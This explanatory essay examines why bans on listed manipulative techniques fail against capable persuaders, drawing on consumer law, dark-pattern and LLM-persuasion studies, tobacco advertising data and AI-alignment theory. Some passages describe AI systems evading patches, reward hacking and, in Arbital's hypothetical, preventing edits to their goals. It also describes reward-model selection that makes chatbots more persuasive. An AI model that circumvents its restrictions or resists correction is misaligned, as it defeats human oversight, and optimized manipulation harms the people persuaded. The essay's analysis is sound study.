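# Why bans on listed manipulative techniques fail against capable persuaders

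## What is a ban on listed techniques, and how can it fail?

Many rules against manipulation are enumerated bans, or blacklists, which forbid traders to use particular techniques, such as fake countdown timers, fake reviews or bogus closing-down sales. In Britain, Schedule 20 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists 32 commercial practices that are unlawful in all circumstances. Number 7 is falsely stating that an offer will last only for a limited time in order to make the customer decide at once. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's main consumer regulator, illustrates this practice in its guidance on the Act, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), with a countdown clock that restarts when it reaches zero. An enforcer who finds such a clock does not have to show that it changed anyone's decision.

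Suppose an online shop takes down a clock like that to comply, and replaces it with a notice that ten people are looking at the item right now. The notice is true, but the warehouse is full, so shoppers have no reason to hurry, and the notice makes them hurry anyway. Number 7 does not cover the notice, because it mentions no time limit and contains no false statement. Dinmore (2023), in *Urgency claims and price reduction claims*, an open letter from the CMA to online businesses, described both tricks, the clock and the notice, and called both likely to mislead.

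The clock and the notice are both persuasion in the broad sense, which covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Truthfully telling a customer that a coat is waterproof is also persuasion. Manipulation is narrower and means influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. People disagree about its exact definition, including whether to define it by its methods or its effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that includes both exploiting biases and misrepresenting information. On that view, the viewer notice could reasonably count as manipulation even though every word in it is true.

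A ban on listed techniques is the simplest kind of method-based rule, under which whether influence is forbidden depends on how the persuader did it. Under an outcome-based rule, it depends on the effect on people's beliefs, choices or welfare. California's privacy statute is close to purely outcome-based in its treatment of dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Strahilevitz (2022) pointed out in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation to the state's privacy agency, that the statute defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

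British law mixes the types, so the invented shop would still be in trouble there. Outside the list of 32, a presentation that deceives is unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer take a different decision. That rule joins a method to an effect, although the CMA can apply it without evidence that any actual customer was affected, since the average consumer is a legal construct. There is also a general clause, an open-ended prohibition on falling short of "professional diligence", which covers conduct that is on no list. The guidance includes an example like the viewer notice, a pop-up about ten sales in five minutes when stock is plentiful, and classes it as deceptive presentation. The shop has avoided only the list, so a jurisdiction with no other rule would have nothing to charge it with.

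### Three kinds of failure

After a ban, regulators may find that shoppers buy just as hurriedly as before. This has at least three possible explanations, and the right response depends on which one applies.

The shop may have failed to comply and left the clock running, which is common enough. The Dutch consumer authority, ACM, ran an automated check on thousands of online stores and found hundreds of countdown timers. Timers are lawful in the Netherlands if the deal really does end. In 41 cases the deal did not end, or a new timer appeared with the same or a better offer. The wording of the rule was not at fault in those cases, so rewriting it would not have helped. Dealing with non-compliance takes detection, proof and penalties, all of which are scarce. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine people who work in or alongside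 enforcement bodies in the European Union. One consumer official told them that regulators could not fine 30,000 businesses in a hundred years. A scan of a web page cannot establish whether a low-stock message matches the stock, so someone has to demand the records or inspect the premises. Some firms block visits to their websites from government addresses, and another interviewee expected that a site might restore its old design within a year.

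The invented shop circumvented the rule by obeying its words while producing the effect it was meant to prevent. Many techniques make this possible. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested several ways of selling the same dubious data-protection plan to American adults. One message warned that three trial memberships remained and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds. Another didn't mention time or stock, but said that 1,657 other participants had accepted in the last three weeks. A ban on false deadlines would remove the first message but not the second. Strahilevitz also classed obstruction (making refusal laborious) and nagging as techniques that rarely or never involve fraud, so a firm that gave up every false statement could still try both.

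A shop may lose little by such a switch. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, reported survey figures from the firm Qubit on how much various techniques raised revenue per visit. Deadlines brought an average gain of 1.5%, messages about what other customers were doing 2.3%, and low-stock notices 2.9%. These averages do not come from a head-to-head trial in one shop, and they do not separate honest notices from misleading ones. Still, nothing in them suggests that deadlines were irreplaceable.

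More inspectors would not help against circumvention, because they would find that the shop had removed the clock. Regulators have to widen the rule, either by adding to the list faster or by wording it to cover the effect. The CMA's settlement with Wowcher, a British discount-deals site, is an example of the second approach. *Urgently Misleading*, a note on the case by the law firm RPC, explains that the undertakings of July 2024 forbid countdown timers where the same or a similar deal will continue shortly afterwards. They also forbid marketing claims that give a false impression that customers must act quickly. This second ban covers an effect instead of naming a device, so it would also catch the viewer notice and whatever replaced it.

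The remaining possibility is mistargeting, where the technique on the list was never what moved people. The shop takes the clock down, puts nothing in its place, and sells as much as before. This may be true of countdown timers. *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* (2023), a paper in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, combined a meta-analysis with experiments and concluded that limited-time offers may not give the boost online that they give in physical shops. Its explanation is that an online deadline reminds shoppers that someone is trying to sell to them. The boost could return when the retailer gave an outside reason for the deadline, such as the customer's birthday. Deadlines may therefore still work online, but the evidence shows that a notorious technique can be unreliable. Akbulut and colleagues found something similar in conversations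 with AI systems. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

The way to prevent mistargeting is to research what influences people before drafting the list. Enforcing a mistargeted ban more strictly only removes countdown clocks from more shops. That may still be worth doing, since a false deadline is a lie whether or not it works. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done to a person's reasoning by the attempt, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A mistargeted ban can reduce process harm without reducing outcome harm.

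The three failures look the same in sales figures alone. Visiting the website will reveal non-compliance, at least when the firm is not hiding it. Circumvention is harder to distinguish from mistargeting, since in both cases the clock has gone and sales have held up. Telling them apart would require removing the clock for a random half of visitors and showing them nothing in its place. If their purchases fell, the clock had been working and the notice now has the same effect; if not, the clock had no effect on sales. The shop can run that test in an afternoon, but the regulator usually cannot and has to guess the result.

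Of these failures, only circumvention gets worse, more or less by definition, as the persuader becomes more skilled. Any shopkeeper can leave an illegal clock running, and although skill helps a firm hide the violation, catching it is still a matter of enforcement. A ban aimed at the wrong technique misses clumsy and skilled sellers alike. To circumvent a ban, a persuader has to find a permitted way to get the same effect, and some are much better at this than others.

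### What makes a persuader capable

An optimizer is any person, firm or AI system that searches among options for the one that scores best on a goal. Here, a persuader is capable to the extent that it optimizes well, which has little to do with eloquence. A more capable persuader may try more options, test them faster, or model its audience well enough to discard weak options without testing them.

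A/B testing is the ordinary commercial example. A firm shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors, keeps whichever sells more, and then tests it against a new version. Large firms run thousands of such tests. Nobody involved has to understand why a version won or intend to mislead anyone, because the test records only purchases, not the reasons for them. The CMA evidently sees the danger, since Dinmore advised businesses to check that their proposed claims were legal before testing began, when revenue from a winning version does not yet give the firm a reason to keep it. Strahilevitz told the Californian agency that outsiders were "playing catch up" with the social scientists whom firms employ to run these tests.

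His experiments with Luguri also suggest that such testing might lead firms to mild dark patterns. In a control group, 11% of people accepted the data-protection plan. A mild set of dark patterns raised that to 26%, and an aggressive set raised it to 42%. But the aggressive set made people angry, and 11.1% of those who saw it abandoned the survey, compared with 1.5% of those who saw the mild set. A firm that wants repeat customers as well as immediate sales therefore has reason to choose the mild set. Legislators who work from complaints are also less likely to have heard about mild techniques.

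Language models can carry out the same kind of search inside a single conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue with British adults about political issues and measured how far opinions moved compared with a control group. For one method, they trained a second model, known as a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a given reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the shift produced by a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 percentage points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model of the time. The gain came from having a dozen options and a decent forecast of how the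 audience would react, without any change to the persuading model itself.

The same method added only 0.63 points on average to the commercial models in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models may produce more uniform replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose between. If they are right, more options help only to the extent that they differ, and having twelve versions of one argument would be little better than having one.

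Training on persuasive material does not guarantee capability either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) put the same small Llama model through successive stages of training and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively on request. Further training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by a modest 0.30 standard deviations relative to the conspiracy-trained model. A last stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing (0.03). Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with no significant gain from having models imitate successful conversations and a clear gain from selecting among replies. However, they tested live conversations and selected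 each reply during the exchange, whereas Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues tested fixed texts and trained the model's preferences beforehand. It seems safest to judge a persuader's capability by its results rather than by what it was trained on.

### The claim in two strengths

The effect of a list of banned techniques is the difference between what a persuader achieves when it obeys the list and what it would achieve without the list. The strong claim against such bans is that this difference is always zero, because the persuader always finds an unlisted technique that works equally well. One well-documented case in which a list reduced what a persuader achieved, and no other technique made up the loss, would refute this claim.

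The moderate form of the claim is that a list has less effect as the persuader searches more widely. If the Qubit averages described a single shop, a shopkeeper who knew only about deadlines would lose the whole 1.5% when deadlines were banned, while one who had already tried messages about other customers would lose nothing. Under the moderate claim, a list can work well against the first shopkeeper, and its effect need not fall to zero against the second. Testing the claim requires comparing persuaders who search narrowly with persuaders who search widely under the same ban, or following one persuader as its search improves.

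Persuaders can be hard to count. Rossi and Parkin note that small businesses may use dark patterns without knowing it, because outside suppliers build them into the software they sell to shops. A list may therefore fail even against a corner shop that removes a banned timer and has no idea what else to try. If the shop's supplier tests its designs across all its clients, the next update may bring a replacement that took a very wide search to find.

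## Why does blocking one technique lead a capable persuader to another?

A ban removes one of a persuader's options without changing its goal. A shop that used countdown clocks that restart to hurry customers into buying will still want hurried purchases after the law forbids the clocks, and it will judge its remaining options by how well they produce them. Writers on AI safety call the option it is likely to pick the "nearest unblocked strategy", meaning the permitted option most like the forbidden one. They developed the idea for AI systems whose programmers are trying to restrain them, but it applies to any optimizer facing a list of banned techniques.

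### The argument and its conditions

The standard account is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). It concerns a system that chooses among plans using a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Suppose plan X scores highest, but the programmers dislike it and subtract a penalty from the score of any plan they classify as X. Every other plan keeps its old score, so the system now picks the best of those. This is often a close variant of X, because plans that resemble X probably share the features that made it score well.

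The entry gives the example of a system whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers add computing power, the system can conceive of more plans, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for administering heroin. The system, now slightly smarter, turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the current schedule of prohibited substances, and it considers how to research a new drug that isn't on any schedule. They manage to define a category that covers forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug. The system then plans to build a separate machine to do it and, when they exclude machines, to pay humans to do it. After they exclude all involuntary drugging, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. When they penalize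 persuading people to use drugs, it goes back to taking out the landladies' garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes capable enough to stop anyone from editing its goal, and it finds that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

Each patch in this story permanently stops the system from planning what the patch bans, but between patches the range of plans the system can generate grows. A period without problems after a ban is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete, because the system may not have found the next plan yet.

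The argument holds only under certain conditions, which Arbital lists. First, the search must continue by the same criterion when something blocks it. A salesman who knows only one script fails this condition, because he has nothing to fall back on if he loses it. Second, the domain must be too rich for the rule-maker to check every option similar to the forbidden one. In noughts and crosses, someone who forbids the centre square can inspect the other eight and confirm that none is nearly equivalent. Finally, the rule-maker must be unable to state exactly what counts as success. Chess has too many bad moves to list, but programmers don't need to list them, because they can define checkmate and let the program search for it. Persuasion by a firm that tests its messages seems to meet all these conditions. An exact definition of manipulation might help a regulator as the definition of checkmate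 helps a chess programmer, but people still dispute what manipulation is.

A commenter on the entry, whom its author addresses as Paul, objected that sensible engineers would not build a system to maximize a crude goal minus a list of exceptions, since that design "looks totally doomed". On this view, the problem is a reason to choose another design. The author replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximizing something over a rich space of options anyway. Whoever is right about AI, the objection has little force in consumer law, because a regulator does not design the persuader. The firm already has a goal, and a blacklist adds exceptions to it.

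The heroin story has a real parallel in drug law. From 2009, Britain controlled new synthetic drugs by naming substances or chemical families, and producers kept replacing them with compounds the law didn't yet cover. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, examined which drugs toxicologists found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. Detections of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, reached 112 in 2021. That year China, a main source of these drugs, banned whole families of them by core chemical structure, and in 2022 detections fell to 14. Three of the 14 were compounds outside the ban. According to *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of “Indazole-3-Carboxamide” and “Isatin Acyl Hydrazone” (OXIZID)*, manufacturers appear to have moved to different core structures.

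The broad ban still coincided with a much larger fall than the earlier British controls did, at least in the one year of data available after it. Rock and colleagues caution that they can show only the timing of the fall, not its cause. They also found that substitutes need not be close variants. After a British act of 2016 outlawed the supply of almost any psychoactive substance, users of new stimulants appear to have returned to cocaine, which may be more lethal. Cocaine was already illegal, so suppliers and users were breaking the law rather than getting around it.

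### Learning the reason behind a ban

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a way to avoid endless patching. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and later a red one, and they add a patch each time. Armstrong proposed treating the patches as examples from which the robot would infer that it should not break vases at all. The robot has to generalize anyway, since even the rule about white vases must apply in every room and every kind of light.

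Vases are an easy case, because the patches resemble each other and the general rule is short. Armstrong hoped that a system could generalize much further and, given patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people, work out that it must not imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether any set of examples could be deep enough for that, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the human instead. In a later comment, Armstrong no longer really agreed with the post but gave no reasons.

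The examples have to be varied enough to exclude narrow readings, and the learner has to favour the intended reading. One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn a fairly simple rule that fits their data. This helps with vases, because "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another pointed out that the same tendency does harm when the unwanted reading is simpler. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits all the evidence and is much simpler than the values that led them to press it. Arbital's companion entry *Patch resistance* raises the more general worry that what people want has many independent parts, so a system can learn one correctly without learning the others.

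Correctly inferring the reason behind the bans is also useless unless the system acts on it. A retailer's lawyers know why the law forbids false deadlines, and they can use that knowledge to find a permitted message with the same effect. So either the persuader has to adopt that reason as part of its own goal, or someone else has to enforce it. Under a general clause, a court enforces it by working out what the listed practices have in common and holding the firm to that, whether or not the firm cares.

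### An illustration of how much a ban costs the persuader

The argument so far shows that a persuader will move to its next-best technique, but not how much worse that technique will be. A ban would work well if the listed techniques had only weak substitutes. A toy model shows what that difference depends on, using invented strengths that don't describe any real market.

Suppose a persuader knows n techniques, each with a strength drawn independently at random, and always uses the strongest one allowed. A larger n represents a wider search. If a regulator bans the ten strongest techniques (k = 10), the persuader switches to the eleventh strongest.

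Suppose first that the strengths of the n techniques follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance that a technique is stronger than x is e^(−x). Among techniques that exceed a given level, the excess follows the same distribution. The strongest technique therefore beats the second by 1 on average, the second beats the third by 1/2, the third beats the fourth by 1/3, and so on down to the weakest, which exceeds zero by 1/n. These gaps add up to the expected strength of the best technique, H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. Banning the top k techniques removes the first k gaps and leaves H(n) − H(k), so a ban on the top 10 lowers the expected strength of the best available technique by H(10), or about 2.93.

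If strengths instead follow a Pareto distribution with shape 2, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under the exponential. The expected strength of the second-best technique is half that of the best, the third's is three quarters of the second's, and the fourth's is five sixths of the third's. Multiplying the ten fractions from the best technique to the eleventh shows that the eleventh has about 0.18 times the expected strength of the best, whatever the value of n.

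| Techniques known (n) | Exponential: expected best before and after the ban | Share kept | Pareto: expected best before and after the ban | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.19, 2.26 | 44% | 17.7, 3.1 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 9.79, 6.86 | 70% | 177, 31 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39, 11.46 | 80% | 1,772, 312 | 18% |

Strengths might also have a ceiling, since nobody can persuade more than the whole audience. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the persuader keeps 90% of its strength at n = 100 and 99.9% at n = 10,000.

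The strong claim, that a list never has any effect, is false in all these cases. Whether the moderate claim is true, that a list has less effect as the persuader searches more widely, depends on the distribution. With a ceiling it is true, because the loss shrinks towards zero. In the exponential case the loss stays at 2.93 however widely the persuader searches, and only its share of the total falls. In the Pareto case the claim is false, because the loss grows and its share of the total stays the same. In that case a few exceptional techniques account for most of what the persuader can do, and a list that names them is effective at any level of search.

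A persuader can still recover its original strength by searching more widely. One that knew 100 techniques before the ban would do so by knowing about 1,900 in the exponential case and about 3,200 in the Pareto case, even if the regulator updates the list each time to ban the current top ten. A heavy tail makes the ban look effective when the restrained persuader is compared with an unrestrained one that knows the same techniques, but the restrained persuader can still improve by learning more.

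Evidence on which distribution is realistic is mixed. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) concluded in *A/B Testing* that how a firm should divide its experiments among new ideas depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare large successes. A later abstract of the paper, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, reports "extremely fat tails" in experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. That favours the Pareto case, although most changes to a search engine are not attempts to persuade anyone.

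The strengths of political advertisements look much more even. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was roughly half the average effect. Under the exponential distribution it would equal the average, and under the Pareto distribution with shape 2 it would be infinite. If strengths followed a bell curve with this spread, a ban on the best ten of 100 techniques would leave the persuader with about 72% of its strength. However, the standard deviation does not determine the shape of the extreme tail, and these were all professional advertisements of one kind. Techniques that range from a pop-up to a month of conversation with a chatbot could differ far more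 in strength.

### Close variants and missed techniques

The model favours the regulator by drawing strengths independently, so a banned technique has no near-copy of similar strength. Under the nearest unblocked strategy argument, such copies should be common. If the strongest technique has one variant that is 90% as strong and that the ban's wording doesn't cover, the persuader keeps at least 90% of its strength, even in the Pareto case. Regulators can limit this by banning families of techniques instead of individual ones, as China did with synthetic cannabinoids, but someone then has to define each family.

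The model also assumes that the regulator knows the persuader's ten strongest techniques. Suppose instead that the persuader knows 10,000 techniques, and the regulator knows a random 100 of them and bans the ten strongest of those. The chance that the persuader's strongest technique is banned is 1%. The persuader keeps about 99.9% of its expected strength in the exponential case and about 99.5% in the Pareto case. Heavy tails therefore help the regulator only if it can find the exceptional techniques.

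Even experts may find it hard to identify the strongest techniques. Hewitt and colleagues coded campaign advertisements for features that scholars and campaign professionals believe to matter, including tone, messenger, emotional appeal, and whether the advertisement gave new facts. These features explained very little of the variation in effect, and some that predicted success in the lower-level races of 2018 did not do so in 2020. Legislators who list banned techniques have to define them by nameable features like these. The advertisements were ordinary campaign material rather than manipulation, so the finding does not carry over directly, but it gives little reason to expect the most recognizable techniques to be the strongest.

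Heavy tails can also cause problems for a company that gives up on lists and instead trains an AI persuader to maximize an imperfect score for honest helpfulness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses the optimization of such a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a strong optimizer can end up with replies that score very well because the score is badly wrong about them, while their true value tends towards zero. With milder errors, the true value can still rise with the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome also depends on how the error is related to the goal.

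### Incomplete lists and incomplete objectives

A list of forbidden techniques leaves out some of what its drafters care about. Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts, which cannot provide for every contingency. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to the difficulty of writing objectives for AI systems, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how much harm such omissions can do.

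In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot pursues only this objective and keeps going until its score is as high as possible.

If the robot settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by slightly reducing an unmentioned attribute and using the freed resources on a mentioned one, so it would not have settled.

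That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is one. Optimization will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness requires that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that give the person at least that much is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This is typical where returns diminish, so that each further unit of an attribute adds less for the resources it uses. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so without it unlimited loss is no longer guaranteed.

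Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommender system, the software that decides which posts a user sees. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

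A regulator's list resembles this objective. The regulator cares about many aspects of fair dealing, such as true deadlines, honest claims about stock and an easy way to refuse, but the list protects only some of them. A firm that can no longer gain sales by sacrificing the protected aspects will look for ways to gain them by sacrificing the others, for instance by obstructing or nagging customers.

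The robot only partly resembles a firm, because it pursues the attributes in its objective, while a firm pursues sales and treats the list as a constraint. Unlimited loss also requires an unprotected attribute that can fall very far and an optimizer that never stops. An angry customer who leaves the website limits the fall and stops the optimization. The theorem therefore does not prove that blacklists fail, but it supports the narrower point that protecting some attributes can shift the damage to others. Like the recommender example, it also supports the point that moderate optimization of an incomplete objective can do good before it does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly says that an omission in an AI evaluation leads to gaming only if the optimizer can exploit it.

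A more recent theorem reaches a milder conclusion from weaker assumptions. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) consider an agent with limited effort whose evaluators check only some dimensions of quality. Even if the agent partly shares its principal's real aims, it puts too little effort into at least some of the unchecked dimensions as long as the evaluation has some influence on it. The outcome is worse than the ideal, though it may still be good. They also assume that interactions between tools create new dimensions of quality, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than that, the share of dimensions checked falls towards zero. Persuasive techniques may combine in the same way. A set of 32 techniques forms 496 pairs, and a rule-maker who vets techniques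 one at a time will have considered none of them.

Basing an AI system's objective on outcomes instead does not remove the difficulty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a highly capable system's pursuit of a fixed outcome-based objective leads to catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount yields good results. This result concerns the goals a system pursues, so it does not directly show that laws forbidding certain effects fail. But it suggests that any fixed description of a good outcome will be harder to rely on when a capable enough system optimizes for it.

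One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined is to require the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain for the person. Arbital recommends a similar measure, a whitelist that limits a system to approved strategies. Either measure would stop a persuader from switching to an unlisted technique, but it would also forbid harmless innovations until someone approves them. Nobody has a reliable way to make a machine preserve things that its designers have not named.

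The other remedy is to keep updating the objective so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and the person can revise the objective before the robot has changed the world very much. A regulator who relies on amending a list must likewise amend it faster than a persuader can find and exploit a replacement technique.

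## What did a century of trade and advertising rules show?

When the US Congress set up the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police competition between businesses, it had to choose between a list of banned practices and a general clause. It chose the general clause, and made "unfair methods of competition" unlawful without defining them. The US Supreme Court quoted the legislators' reasons in *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc* (1934), a case about children's sweets.

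The Senate committee behind the bill had considered defining and forbidding each unfair practice of the day. It was dissuaded by a representative of the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, who argued that there were too many practices to define and that, once Congress had written 20 of them into the law, "it would be quite possible to invent others". Senator Newlands, who introduced the bill, called drafting such a list "a hopeless task", since a condemned practice soon comes back in a different form. The House members who negotiated the final text agreed. "There is no limit to human inventiveness in this field," they wrote, so Congress would have to start again as soon as it had banned every known practice.

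Apart from the problem of circumvention, they also objected that no definition would fit every kind of business in every part of the country, because conduct that does harm in some circumstances may do good in others. A list can therefore forbid beneficial conduct as well as miss harmful conduct.

These were predictions, but in the same year Congress passed a second law, the Clayton Act, which did list practices. It banned buying a competitor's stock where this would substantially reduce competition. In a speech, *The Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer* (1938), FTC commissioner Freer said that the main effect had been to make firms merge instead. A company could buy its rival's factories and other assets, which the Act did not mention. The Supreme Court even let a company that had bought stock illegally escape the ban by acquiring the assets and then disposing of the stock, both after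 the FTC had begun proceedings. Freer was asking for wider powers, so he had an interest in describing the old ones as useless, and he partly blamed narrow court rulings. Still, this is a clear case of circumvention, and Congress did not add asset purchases to the ban until 1950.

The general clause also had a gap, because it covered only methods of competition and harm to customers was not enough to violate it. When the FTC acted against a company that advertised a dangerous thyroid product as a safe slimming remedy, the Supreme Court refused to enforce the order because the FTC had not shown that the advertising harmed any competitor. According to Freer, the FTC then spent much of its time and money proving injury to competitors, even where the injury to consumers was plain. Congress widened the clause in 1938 to cover "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

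### The penny candy case

Keppel made penny candy, which shops sold by the piece. Its "break and take" packs added a gamble. One pack held 120 one-cent pieces, four of which had a cent hidden in the wrapper, so one purchase in thirty was free. Another held 60 pieces priced at one, two or three cents, and the child learned the price only after choosing and unwrapping a piece. The average price was two and a half cents. In a pack of 200, a few pieces had coloured centres that won prizes, such as more candy or a set of pencils.

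A display card in the shop explained the scheme, so there was no deception. The candy was smaller or of lower quality than candy sold without a gamble at a comparable price, but children preferred it, and shops near schools sold much of it to schoolchildren. Makers of ordinary candy lost trade. Many refused to copy the packs because they thought it wrong to encourage children to gamble, while others reluctantly adopted them. By the time of the case, at least forty manufacturers were using the method.

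Keppel argued that it had deceived nobody, that it was not creating a monopoly, and that its rivals could sell the same packs. An appeals court agreed and set aside the FTC's order. The Supreme Court restored it, reasoning that Keppel was exploiting children, who could not protect themselves, and was forcing its competitors to adopt a practice they considered wrong or lose business. The Court added that the law had long treated gambling devices as contrary to public policy. Keppel also contended that state gambling laws did not cover its packs, but the Court saw no need to decide whether they did.

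The Court said that the statute did not authorize the FTC to censor businessmen's morals, and it declined to say that the FTC could ban every unethical practice "regardless of its particular character or consequences". New practices would have to be judged as they arose. Because the statute did not list the practices it banned, a firm reading it in 1934 could not have known exactly what it forbade.

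Some scholars think Congress intended even less. Werden, in *Unfair Methods of Competition under Section 5*, argues that the clause was aimed only at conduct that shuts out rivals and is likely to create or maintain a monopoly, and that Congress never gave the FTC open-ended authority. *Keppel* is hard to reconcile with this reading, because the Court upheld the order in an industry with dozens of sellers and no prospect of monopoly.

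The case shows that a general clause can catch a practice that is on no list and involves no lie. Nothing in it suggests that candy makers took up gambling packs because a law had stopped them from doing something else, so it is not evidence of substitution. The process was also slow, and many similar complaints remained pending at the FTC until the Court ruled.

### Tobacco companies and the channels left open

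Advertising bans are a better test of the prediction, because governments have closed some channels and left others open. Most of these bans list media or products rather than manipulative techniques, and a newspaper advertisement isn't necessarily more or less manipulative than a television one. But a firm that loses a channel has the same reason to look for the next best one as a firm that loses a technique. Tobacco is the best documented case, because the FTC has required American cigarette companies to report what they spend on marketing.

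In 1970, cigarette companies spent about 61% of their advertising and promotion money on television and radio. A federal ban ended cigarette commercials on both at the start of 1971. The FTC's *Cigarette Report For 1999* (2001) shows that, between 1970 and 1975, annual spending rose from $14 million to $104 million on newspapers, from $50 million to $131 million on magazines, and from $7 million to $84 million on outdoor advertising. Total spending rose from $361 million to $491 million, roughly keeping pace with inflation even though the companies had lost their main advertising channel.

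Americans did not smoke less in the first years after the ban on broadcast cigarette commercials. Sales per adult rose from 3,969 cigarettes in 1970 to 4,112 in 1973 and did not drop below the 1970 figure until 1978. The political scientist Doron argued that the ban had suited the industry's interests. Before the ban, broadcasters had to carry free anti-smoking messages to balance the commercials, and most of these messages disappeared along with the commercials. Smoking may have held up because of that loss rather than because newspaper advertising replaced television commercials.

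The next large restriction came from a settlement between the cigarette companies and the American states in November 1998. Among other things, it required the companies to remove their billboards by April 1999.

| US cigarette marketing, $ million | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor advertising | 294.7 | 53.8 |
| Public transport | 40.2 | 5.6 |
| Newspapers | 29.4 | 51.0 |
| Magazines | about 281 | 377.4 |
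| Direct mail | 57.8 | 94.6 |
| Advertising in shops | 290.7 | 329.4 |
| Payments to retailers | 2,880 | 3,540 |
| Bonus offers, such as "buy one, get one free" | 1,560 | 2,560 |
| All spending, including categories not shown | 6,730 | 8,240 |

The companies cut spending on billboard and public transport advertising by about $275 million. Their spending on newspapers, magazines, direct mail and advertising in shops rose by about $193 million, equal to 70% of that cut. The minutes of the US government's Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health mention evidence from Massachusetts that magazine advertising increased particularly in titles with many young readers, although one aim of the settlement was to keep cigarette advertising away from the young. Payments to retailers and bonus offers grew by about $1.66 billion, six times the cut, so most of this growth cannot have come from the billboard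 and public transport budget. The companies had also raised prices steeply to pay for the settlement, which gave them a separate reason to offer discounts.

In *Changes at the Point-of-Sale for Tobacco Following the 1999 Tobacco Billboard Ban*, Wakefield, Terry and colleagues (2000) examined whether tobacco marketing in shops increased after the billboards came down. Between February and June 1999, observers visited 3,464 tobacco retailers in 191 communities, 1,484 of them before the ban and 1,980 afterwards. The share of shops with a tobacco promotion rose from 43% to 52%, the share offering a gift with a purchase from 4% to 9%, and the share with advertising outside from 55% to 60%. Advertising in the car parks of petrol stations hardly changed.

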